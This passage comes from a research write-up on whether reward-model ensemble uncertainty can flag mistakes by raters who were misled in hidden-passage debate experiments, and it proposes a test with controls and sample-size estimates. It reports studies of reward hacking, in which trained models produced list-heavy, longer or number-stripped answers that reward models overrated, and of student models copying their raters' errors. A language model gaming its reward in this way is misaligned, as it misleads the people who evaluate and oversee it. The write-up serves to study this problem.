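To find out why, Gleave and Irving needed data with a known amount of noise. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and used it as an artificial rater, drawing each label at random according to its predicted probabilities. They then trained ensembles on a subset of these labels and measured the error on each item as the distance between the ensemble's probability and the artificial rater's. The rank correlation between this error and the disagreement among ensemble members was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42,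 the best result in any of their tests. If error and disagreement are related as normally distributed variables are, 0.36 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67 for separating the half of the items with larger errors from the rest.

That is a moderate success, but the artificial rater was right by definition. If the rater had made the same mistake as the judge of "The Avenger", an ensemble that learned to reproduce the mistake would have had an error of zero. The correlation therefore shows how well disagreement finds items where the ensemble has not yet learned what its raters would choose, but not whether it finds items where the raters chose wrongly.

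### What ensembles reduced, and what their members shared

Two studies in 2023 tested whether ensembles could help prevent overoptimization, also called reward hacking. When developers train a language model against a reward model, the reward keeps rising, but after a while the quality of the answers often falls because the language model has learned to produce answers that the reward model overrates. A reward model that was uncertain about those answers could help prevent this.

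Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models on labels from a much larger one and treated the larger one's scores as the truth. They compared three ways of combining the five scores. One was the average and another was the lowest score. The third subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

combined reward = mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

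Here λ sets the size of the penalty. When Coste and colleagues used the combined reward to select the best of up to 12,500 answers, using the lowest score and applying the penalty both prevented overoptimization. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, these two methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, that second penalty had to be 20 times larger, which made the final answers noticeably worse.

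In this experiment, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate the usual disagreement among human raters. Random errors are much easier to overcome than the mistakes of misled judges, because most of the labels are still correct, and collecting more labels makes that majority clearer.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human comparisons for two of its three tasks and reached a less favorable conclusion. It also tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion that ensemble members are too similar because they start from the same language model. The researchers trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each version learned from. For each task, they then made five reward models from each version, or 25 per size.

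All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on comparisons like those in the training data. For summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more when choosing the best of many new answers. When picking the best of 16 summaries, two reward models built on different versions of T5 disagreed more than half the time. Reward models built on the same version tended to overrate the same answers.

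Reward-model ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models to select summaries, the summaries selected by these ensembles beat typical ones 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. But even separately pretrained members shared some mistakes. When the researchers trained an assistant with such an ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length, except in a task that rewarded factual accuracy, where they became shorter and left out numbers. All the members rated these changes as improvements, so disagreement between them gave no warning.

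Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but underestimate it for examples far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They suspect that the problem also affects Monte Carlo dropout, which approximates Bayesian uncertainty by switching off random parts of a network and comparing the predictions.

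A reward model trained on blinded judges' picks could fail in the same way. In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, each extra quote made workers more likely to choose an option. If every member of an ensemble learned this pattern, they would all give a very high score to an argument with twenty quotes, even if no argument in the training data had more than three.

Eisenstein and colleagues' findings also depended on which model judged the results. They first used a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, and then PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2's ratings revealed more reward hacking. The larger reward model had probably learned some of the same mistakes as the ensembles it was evaluating. For the same reason, a larger reward model trained on blinded judges' picks would be a poor substitute for an answer key.

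### Disagreement that varies by subject

In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee and colleagues measured how much their ten reward models disagreed on RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs an accepted response with a rejected one. The table gives the variance across the models, on a reward scale from 1 to 20.

| RewardBench subset | Score of the accepted response (mean variance) | Gap between the two responses (mean variance) | Gap between the two responses (median variance) |
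|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Across the ten models, the scores of single responses varied more for reasoning than for chat, but the gap between the two responses' scores, which determines which response wins, hardly varied for reasoning. Most of the variation in single scores came from some models scoring both responses higher or lower than other models did. A researcher who ranked items by the variance of single scores would therefore mark many reasoning items as uncertain even though the gap was very similar across all ten models.

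These variances don't show whether the models were right. The models also disagreed less on Chat-Hard than on Chat, so disagreement doesn't simply increase with difficulty.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used ten reward models based on Gemma-2B to train the small language model GPT-2, and treated a stronger reward model's scores as the true rewards. They trained 80 copies in the ordinary way and 80 with a method that discourages the language model from changing its behavior where the reward models disagree. The second group's results varied less from copy to copy, which shows that taking disagreement into account can make training more consistent, although the copies could still be consistently wrong.

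The risk-aware paper goes further and divides rewards by their variance. For each response to a prompt, the adjusted score is

S = (R − c) / σ²

where R is the average reward across the ensemble, σ² is its variance, and c is an average for the prompt that gives more weight to low-variance responses. Banerjee and colleagues trained language models with a 20-member ensemble and took a reward model trained on human preferences as the truth. They then estimated how likely training was to make the language model worse than it had been at the start. When they allowed a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to change the most, the probability was 64% with ordinary training, 62% with Coste and colleagues' penalty for disagreement, and 5% with the adjusted score. For the smaller model Pythia, the figures were 38%, 37% and 25%. The same estimates of uncertainty were thus nearly useless in one formula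 and very useful in another.

But the theory behind these methods assumes that each reward equals the true value plus random error that averages to zero. Misled judges violate this assumption because their errors don't average to zero. Dividing by the variance could then make the problem worse. If the variance comes only from sampling, it is inversely proportional to the number of similar training pairs. A misleading argument in 1,000 similar pairs would then get about ten times as much weight as one in 100, although it is no more truthful.

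### Active learning with checkable answers

Duan and colleagues got much better results from active learning than Gleave and Irving did. Their reward model estimates whether each step of a mathematical solution is correct. To save computing time, they added several output layers, or heads, to a single model instead of training separate models. A larger model, QwQ-32B, labeled a solution only if the heads' average confidence in one of its steps fell below 95% or their predictions had a standard deviation above 0.005.

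Duan and colleagues tested this reward model on ProcessBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. Trained on half of the 100,000 labels, it did as well as a model trained on all of them and scored 3.3 points higher than one trained on a random half. An error on ProcessBench is a failure to find a real mistake, so this standard is much closer to the truth than agreement with raters. Selecting by both confidence and disagreement worked better than selecting by either alone.

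One likely reason for the difference is that mathematical steps are usually either right or wrong, while people often disagree about summaries. Another is that QwQ-32B could check the steps it labeled. A blinded judge has neither advantage. Duan and colleagues also selected solutions before labeling them, so they showed that labels for uncertain solutions were especially useful, but did not show that the reward model was uncertain about solutions with wrong labels.

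The low threshold of 0.005 also suggests that the heads usually made almost identical predictions. In the earlier example with 100 similar pairs, sampling error alone gave a standard deviation of 0.03, six times as large. Sharing most of a network may be good enough for choosing useful examples, but it leaves little room for the heads' estimates of rater reliability to differ. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a reward model with three heads also reduced overoptimization compared with an ordinary one, but the standard was again a larger reward model.

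### Students that copy a weaker teacher

The most direct evidence on whether models copy their raters' mistakes comes from experiments in which the rater is a weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small language model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. They measured success as the share of the gap that the student recovered:

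share recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm. On standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In reward modeling, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. The reward-modeling data came from ChatGPT's training, and the response that human raters had preferred was counted as correct. A teacher's mistake therefore meant that it failed to predict the raters' choice, which may itself have been wrong.

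In Khan and colleagues' hidden-passage data, human judges were right in 78% of consultancies, while a model with the full story scored 92.5%. A reward model that recovered 10% of that gap would be right 79.5% of the time, which is very little improvement. If it recovered half, it would be right about 85% of the time.

Burns and colleagues also found that students' agreement with their teachers was often higher than the teachers' accuracy. This can happen only if the student copies some of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose 80 of the teacher's 100 labels are right and the student agrees with 90. At most 80 of those agreements are on correct labels, so the student must have copied at least 10 of the 20 mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

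When the student was much larger than the teacher, its reward-modeling accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap, but Burns and colleagues needed the correct labels to know when to stop. First training the student to predict the text of the responses, without any labels, recovered another 10 to 20 points. Together, the two changes brought the share of the gap recovered to 30–40%.

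### Mistakes that a student can predict

In a smaller experiment, Burns and colleagues varied the kind of mistake while keeping the teacher's accuracy the same. They represented science questions as long lists of numerical features taken from inside a language model. The teachers were simple classifiers that saw only some of the features, while the student saw all of them. The student hardly improved on its teachers and copied many of their mistakes. When Burns and colleagues replaced these mistakes with random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random mistakes to those of a limited teacher, the student recovered roughly the teacher's original accuracy.

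This is close to training a reward model on both the transcript and the story, using labels from judges who saw only the transcript. The teacher made mistakes because its view was limited. The student could reproduce them because it had everything the teacher had, and having additional information was not enough to make the student use it. However, the student was a very simple model, and a large language model may find the right answer easier to learn than a judge's particular mistake.

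Burns and colleagues warn that language models may imitate people's errors more easily than a small model's errors, because they have learned from enormous amounts of human writing. A reward model may already represent how readers respond to a confident tone or a well-chosen quote.

The method that helped most on the language tasks in Burns and colleagues' experiments was a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teachers and the largest students, this raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied fewer mistakes. But a student trained this way should be confident when it rejects a wrong label, so its uncertainty would not reveal the mistake.

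Burns and colleagues also found that a model can contain more information about the right answer than you can tell from its output. They used correct labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On language tasks, the probe was 72% accurate with the original model and 78% accurate after they trained the model on a weaker model's labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. This suggests that a probe might find rater mistakes that don't affect the reward model's uncertainty. However, a developer would need some correct answers to train the probe, and the probe would have to work on questions for which the developer has none.

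*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) develops a theory of these results. It shows that a student's calibration depends on how well calibrated its teacher is and how closely training makes the student fit the teacher's labels. For numerical prediction tasks, the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. The assumptions are needed because a student can also disagree with its teacher when the teacher's labels are correct.

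### What to expect on close calls and confident errors

None of these experiments trained a reward model on labels from blinded or hurried raters and compared its uncertainty with an answer key. Wen et al. and Arnesen et al. came closest because both trained models on blinded judges' verdicts, but neither reported this comparison. Predictions about QuALITY therefore have to be based on other tasks.

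Close-call errors should be relatively easy to recognize as a group. Gleave and Irving's models predicted fairly well how often people would prefer one summary to another, so a reward model should be able to learn which kinds of question divide judges. But the model's preferred answer can be right even when its prediction is near 50%. If 55% of judges choose correctly on a certain type of question and the rest err at random, a model with the story could learn to prefer the right answer every time while still giving it only a 55% chance of being picked. Its uncertainty would correctly reflect the judges' doubt but understate how reliable its own preferences are.

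Confident errors will probably have low uncertainty if many judges were misled by similar arguments. Burns and colleagues' student models copied predictable mistakes, and Eisenstein and colleagues' reward-model ensembles agreed on shared ones. Ensemble members with separate pretraining would be more likely to disagree, but they might still respond to the same persuasive cues because those cues are in the labels they all learn from.

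Confident errors may be easiest to detect before training is complete. Suppose a reward model that can see the story first learns to favor true answers, giving them an 80% chance of being picked. Further training then teaches it which arguments persuade judges. Its probability for the true answer rises to 90% on questions that judges got right and falls to 10% on questions where a persuasive argument misled them. The middle row of the table shows the probabilities when the gap between the two answers' scores is halfway between its values before and after this further training.

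| Stage of training | Judges right: chance given to true answer | Judges right: entropy (bits) | Judges misled: chance given to true answer | Judges misled: entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 0.72 | 80% | 0.72 |
| Halfway | 86% | 0.59 | 40% | 0.97 |
| Late | 90% | 0.47 | 10% | 0.47 |

Only the model halfway through training is less certain about the questions that misled the judges. A researcher who measured uncertainty early or late in training would find no difference and might conclude that the conflict had never affected the reward model. The rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues observed fits this pattern, but stopping training at the best moment recovered only about 5 points of the gap in reward modeling. If that is typical, reward models would become less certain midway through training about only a few of the judges' confident errors.

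## What the datasets have in common and how the test would be run

Checking these predictions requires wrong labels on questions with known answers. The table lists the QuALITY experiments that could supply them. Some counts of wrong labels are estimates from published accuracies.

| Data | Rater's access to the passage | Labels (wrong) | Recorded confidence | Public release | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
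| Parrish and colleagues, one round of arguments | Full story, 90 seconds | About 13,000 (nearly 4,000) | None | Yes | Causes of errors unclear |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Full story, up to 5 minutes | Total not published (13–21%) | Seven-point slider | None announced | Labels unavailable |
| Bowman and colleagues | Full story, 5 minutes | 800 (about 290) | Five levels | None announced | Only four raters |
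| Wen and colleagues | Full story, 3 minutes | At least 1,000 (at least 220) | Five levels | Code; labels unclear | Ratings are not true probabilities |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotes only | 413 (about 83) | Probabilities after every round | Yes | Few errors |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotes only | 3,315 (about 560) | Nine levels, 55% to 95% | Announced | Only 47 test questions |
| Radhakrishnan (model judge) | Quotes only | 500 (about 135) | Model's probabilities | Three transcripts | Judge can guess many answers |
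| Arnesen and colleagues (model judge) | Quotes only | 433 debates (about 100) | Model's probabilities | Code | Judge and reward model may share errors |

In all of these experiments, one text settles the question and the options are fixed. Bowman and colleagues gave raters four options, and the other experiments gave them two. With two options, the analyst can infer the right answer from a wrong pick. Raters in ordinary RLHF often compare open-ended answers that are both partly wrong, so their errors are harder to define. The errors in the table also have a common source, since all the raters lacked some of the evidence.

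The datasets overlap because QuALITY contains only about 380 texts. If a reward model is trained on one team's labels, its training data may therefore include stories from another team's test.

The datasets differ in how often they repeat a question. In their first study, Parrish and colleagues showed the same material to three workers, so a researcher can check whether a reward model predicts how raters split. Khan and colleagues collected about 20 judgments on each test question, but each judgment was of a new transcript. Michael and colleagues averaged only 1.45 human debates per question. No dataset combines many labels, recorded confidence and repeated judgments of the same material.

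Khan and colleagues' data come closest to what the test needs. A researcher could train a model on their earlier experiments, test it on the final phase, and then repeat the test on Michael and colleagues' sessions. The models, prompts and word limits changed between the earlier experiments, but judges' accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92%. The earlier experiments supply only 2,362 labels, but that may be enough for a strong base model, since Arnesen and colleagues improved GPT-4-Turbo's judging with 1,611 transcripts.

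### Preparing the labels and training the models

The researcher should first remove anything in the input that gives away the pick. When Khan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Michael and colleagues' debates, they deleted the judge's last comment because judges often wrote in it which answer they were leaning towards. Earlier comments can contain the same hint, so it would be safer to delete all the judge's comments and check whether the result changes.

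Parrish and colleagues' first dataset also needs to be checked for catch trials, which are easy questions that test whether a worker is paying attention. They made up about 10% of workers' tasks. In the conditions with quotes, the wrong option in a catch trial came with quotes or an argument from a different question. If the released file includes these trials, they would make the reward model look better than it is, because it would be confident on them and workers would rarely get them wrong.

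Next, the researcher splits the data by story, as Khan and colleagues have already done for their dataset. For the other datasets, the researcher could divide the stories into five groups, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every story has been held out once. Models from different rounds may be more or less certain overall, so wrong and right picks should be compared only within a round. Anyone combining datasets must first match the stories across them.

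The researcher then trains an ensemble of about ten reward models on the blinded raters' picks. Each model should be trained on a different random sample of stories, and some should start from a different base model, because models that differ only in their random seed tend to make the same mistakes. The researcher needs three versions of the ensemble, all of which receive the question and both options. The first also receives the transcript, the second the transcript and the story, and the third the story without the transcript.

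Uncertainty about misled raters might rise and then fall during training, so the researcher should save each model at several points. The researcher can then choose the version that best predicts other raters' held-out picks, without using the answer key. The remaining versions would show whether the uncertainty had appeared earlier in training.

Three kinds of input, two measures of uncertainty and two ways of choosing the training labels give 12 results. If uncertainty carried no information and the results were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one being significant at the 5% level. The researcher should therefore name one main result in advance. A sensible choice is mutual information in the ensemble that receives both transcript and story, because mutual information is meant to capture disagreement between models.

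### Scoring the test and ruling out easier explanations

For each held-out pick, the researcher calculates the ensemble's uncertainty and marks the pick right or wrong using the answer key, then computes the AUROC across all picks. Repeating the AUROC calculation among picks with the same stated confidence shows whether the ensemble adds anything to what the raters reported.

The researcher should also score the ensemble's disagreement with each pick, measured as the probability it gives to the answer the rater rejected. If a reward model given the story assigns the true answer an 80% chance on every question, its uncertainty never varies and so has an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting rater errors. Its disagreement has an AUROC of 1, because the model gives the rejected answer 80% when the rater was wrong and 20% when the rater was right.

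Doubtful answer keys need to be treated the same way whether or not the raters agreed with them. Rechecking only the apparent mistakes can remove those caused by a wrong key, but some picks will still be marked correct because they match a wrong key. Michael and colleagues' debaters rated the key after every session, which avoids this problem. Khan and colleagues' data have no such ratings, but a person could read all 47 test stories in 12 to 24 hours and judge the marked answers without knowing how the raters did. The researcher can then repeat the test without the doubtful questions.

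Some questions are hard for both people and models. To measure this effect, the researcher trains a control ensemble on the same inputs but takes the training labels from the answer key. If the control's uncertainty predicts the raters' errors just as well as the original ensemble's, the blinded labels have added nothing, and the original result probably reflects difficulty. Work by Khan and colleagues suggests that such a control is practical. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the human debates, and it became a better judge when trained to give only the correct letter, but a worse one when trained to imitate the judges' written reasoning.

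Another control starts with the correct labels and reverses some at random, matching the share that the raters got wrong. This separates the effect of wrong labels from the effect of misled raters. If the ensemble trained on the raters' real errors is more uncertain about misled picks than this control is, the pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. The researcher should score every ensemble on the same held-out picks and calculate the difference in AUROC directly, because comparing results from different questions would add noise.

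### Two ways to choose the training labels

A developer who has collected labels may want to know which ones to send back for checking. To test whether the reward model's uncertainty can help identify them, the researcher trains the model on all the blinded labels, including the wrong ones. If the data come from Khan and colleagues' earlier experiments, roughly 400 of the 2,362 training labels would be wrong. The reward model can learn what misled those raters, so it may confidently predict similar wrong labels in the test data.

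Another developer may train a reward model on questions people can judge and then use it on questions they can't. Here the researcher trains only on questions raters could judge and tests on the others, to see whether the model becomes uncertain when it has to extrapolate. Reward models are more likely to disagree in this test, because correct labels fit a model that rewards persuasiveness as well as one that rewards agreement with the story. Training on all the labels would have included examples where the persuasive answer conflicts with the story and is marked as preferred.

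Deciding which questions raters can judge is difficult. A developer without an answer key could use agreement, for example by taking the questions in Parrish and colleagues' first dataset on which all three workers chose the same answer. If workers erred independently 30% of the time, they would agree on about 545 of the 1,472 questions, and about 40 of those answers would be wrong. The real number of wrong answers is probably higher, since some questions mislead most people. Selecting by agreement therefore leaves in many of the errors hardest to detect. A researcher can use the key to remove them and study extrapolation alone, but should also report results from the version a developer could run.

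The result can also look much better than it is. Suppose raters got 5 of 100 easy questions wrong and 40 of 100 hard ones. An ensemble that is equally uncertain about every hard question and equally confident about every easy one would have an AUROC of 0.75 overall, but only 0.5 among the hard questions. Its uncertainty reflects that the hard questions are unlike its training data, which is useful for deciding when to distrust raters in general but doesn't identify which of their answers are wrong. The researcher should therefore compare wrong and right picks within the hard set.

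### How many errors the test needs

The standard error of an AUROC depends on the number of wrong picks, w, and the number of right picks, r. For a true AUROC of A, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (w × r)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ approximates the chance that two randomly chosen wrong picks both have higher uncertainty than a right one. Q₂ approximates the chance that one wrong pick has higher uncertainty than each of two right ones. At an AUROC of 0.60, Q₁ is 0.429 and Q₂ is 0.450.

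Michael and colleagues' human debates have 24 wrong and 130 right picks. For a measured AUROC of 0.60, the numerator of the fraction would be 13.4 and the denominator 3,120, giving a standard error of 0.066. The 95% interval would run from 0.47 to 0.73, which includes 0.5.

| Test data | Wrong | Right | Standard error at AUROC 0.60 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debates, Michael and colleagues | 24 | 130 | 0.066 | 0.47–0.73 |
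| All sessions, Michael and colleagues | 83 | 330 | 0.036 | 0.53–0.67 |
| Static debates in the test phase, Khan and colleagues | 29 | 211 | 0.059 | 0.48–0.72 |
| Whole test phase, Khan and colleagues | 161 | 792 | 0.025 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Story-only condition, Parrish and colleagues | About 1,400 | About 3,000 | 0.009 | 0.58–0.62 |

If the true AUROC were 0.60, the human debates would give a statistically significant result only about one time in three. Michael and colleagues would have needed about 520 human debates to raise that chance to four in five. Pooling all 413 of their sessions would raise it nearly as much.

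However, pooling mixes four formats with error rates from 16% to 26%. A reward-model ensemble could therefore reach an AUROC of 0.57 by recognizing only the format and being more uncertain in formats with more errors. The format would be easy to recognize because GPT-4 often repeated quotes. About 35% of the quoted text in AI debates had already appeared in the same session, compared with 3% in human debates.

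The researcher can correct for this by calculating a separate AUROC for each format and averaging the four, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The standard error remains about 0.036, and an ensemble that distinguishes only between formats scores 0.5. The average could still hide a real difference between formats, for example if an ensemble detects errors in debates but not in consultancies.

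All these standard errors assume that the picks are independent, but several sessions often share a story. This widens the intervals when both the raters' errors and the ensemble's uncertainty tend to be similar within a story. The variance grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1) × ρₑ × ρᵤ

where m is the average number of picks per story, ρₑ is the correlation between errors on the same story, and ρᵤ is the correlation between uncertainty scores. Suppose ρₑ is 0.1 and ρᵤ is 0.5. If all of Michael and colleagues' sessions cover about 54 stories, as the human debates do, m is 7.6 and the standard error rises from 0.036 to 0.042. In Khan and colleagues' test phase, m is about 20 and the standard error rises from 0.025 to 0.036, which cancels most of the benefit of the larger sample.

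Errors may cluster less than this. In Michael and colleagues' human debates and consultancies, judges' correctness varied about as much within stories as overall, although these estimates come from few sessions per story. The researcher can avoid guessing the amount of clustering by repeatedly drawing whole stories at random, recalculating the AUROC each time, and measuring how much it varies.

### What each result would show

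| Result | What it would suggest | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC near 0.5, with a narrow interval | Uncertainty does not detect these errors | That the reward model has no information about the right answer |
| AUROC near 0.5, with a wide interval | Too few errors to decide | That uncertainty is useless |
| AUROC below 0.5 | The ensemble is more certain where raters were wrong, perhaps because the same arguments misled many of them | That low uncertainty marks errors, since easy questions also have it |
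| Above 0.5 overall, but near 0.5 among picks with equal confidence | The ensemble has learned which items raters doubt | That it can find errors the raters were unaware of |
| Above 0.5, but the control trained on the answer key does as well | Uncertainty tracks question difficulty | That the model has detected a conflict between the labels and the story |
| Above 0.5, but near 0.5 among transcripts with similar lengths and quote counts | Uncertainty tracks the form of the arguments | That the model has assessed the evidence |
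| Above 0.5 and above the controls, but only when the input includes the story | The model uses evidence its raters lacked | That it would detect errors when raters have all the evidence |
| Above 0.5 at equal confidence without the story | The transcript contains signs of deception, or the model remembers the story | Which of these is responsible |
| Uncertainty near 0.5, but disagreement with the pick well above 0.5 | The model's preferred answer exposes errors | That its uncertainty does |
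| Above 0.5 on hard questions after training on easy ones, but near 0.5 after training on all labels | Training on raters' errors removes the warning | That collecting more labels of the same kind would restore it |

Length and quote count can affect both the raters and the reward model. In Parrish and colleagues' first study, workers preferred longer arguments and options with more quotes. If one side has much more text, an ensemble may confidently predict that raters will choose it. When the two sides look alike, the ensemble may become uncertain and raters may make more mistakes. The AUROC would then exceed 0.5 even if none of the models had compared an argument with the story.

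Khan and colleagues rejected model-written debate arguments outside a range of 70 to 150 words, which limits how much the two sides can differ in length. The number of quotes still varies, and in their tournament between models, the stronger debaters used more verified quotes. A researcher could predict the raters' errors from the number of words and verified quotes on each side, then test whether the ensemble's uncertainty improves the prediction on held-out stories. This adjustment could remove part of a real effect, because a debater who can't find a relevant quote may be defending the wrong answer. It would be best to report the result with and without the adjustment.

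Difficulty raises a similar problem. The control trained on the answer key shows how much difficulty alone can explain, but it may be uncertain for the same reason the raters were wrong, such as a decisive sentence that is hard to find. If the two ensembles score equally well, the uncertainty could still help a developer decide which answers to recheck, but it would not be evidence that the reward model had detected its raters' mistake.

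### Cheap additions to new experiments

Researchers who plan to collect more judgments could make the test much more informative with little extra work. The most useful addition would be to show judges the story after their blinded verdict and then ask them again. Parrish and colleagues did something similar in a pilot for their second study. Judges answered after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, both times without the passage. They then had up to five minutes with the passage before answering a third time.

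A judge who corrects a wrong answer at the last step probably lacked evidence before then. A judge who keeps the wrong answer may have misread the question, reasoned badly, or found an error in the key. The better half of the pilot judges took a median of 117 seconds for this step. At that rate, adding it to all 953 of Khan and colleagues' test judgments would have taken about 31 hours, while their annotators spent more than a thousand hours in total.

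Experimenters could also record the evidence that decides each question. Debaters have already read the story, so they could mark the sentence that best supports the correct answer. Software could then check whether that sentence appeared in the transcript, which would separate judges who never saw the evidence from those who overlooked it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for detailed error annotations in *FindTheFlaws*, noting that most oversight experiments check whether a judge reaches the right verdict but not whether the judge has found the real flaw. Their five datasets contain long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, and experts have either confirmed each solution or identified its errors.

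Researchers could also use these datasets to study errors that a hidden passage can't represent. Recchia and colleagues warn that success on tasks made difficult by artificially limiting information may not carry over to complex real problems. If raters judged the solutions, researchers could run the same test with nothing hidden and see whether the reward model's uncertainty rises at the step the experts marked as wrong.

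Catch trials, which are designed to be easy, would help estimate how many errors come from inattention. In Parrish and colleagues' first study, workers who completed at least five catch trials in a condition had a median accuracy of 88.9% on them, or about one error in nine. These mistakes should be close to random, so a reward model can't be expected to predict them individually. In time-limited experiments, the software could also log which part of the story is on the screen, since it already controls when the text appears and disappears.

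Showing the same transcript to three or more judges would show whether it misleads most people or only a few. If the budget is fixed, though, experimenters should add more stories before adding more judgments per story. With the correlations assumed above, 953 judgments spread over 318 stories, about three per story, would give a standard error of 0.027 instead of 0.036.
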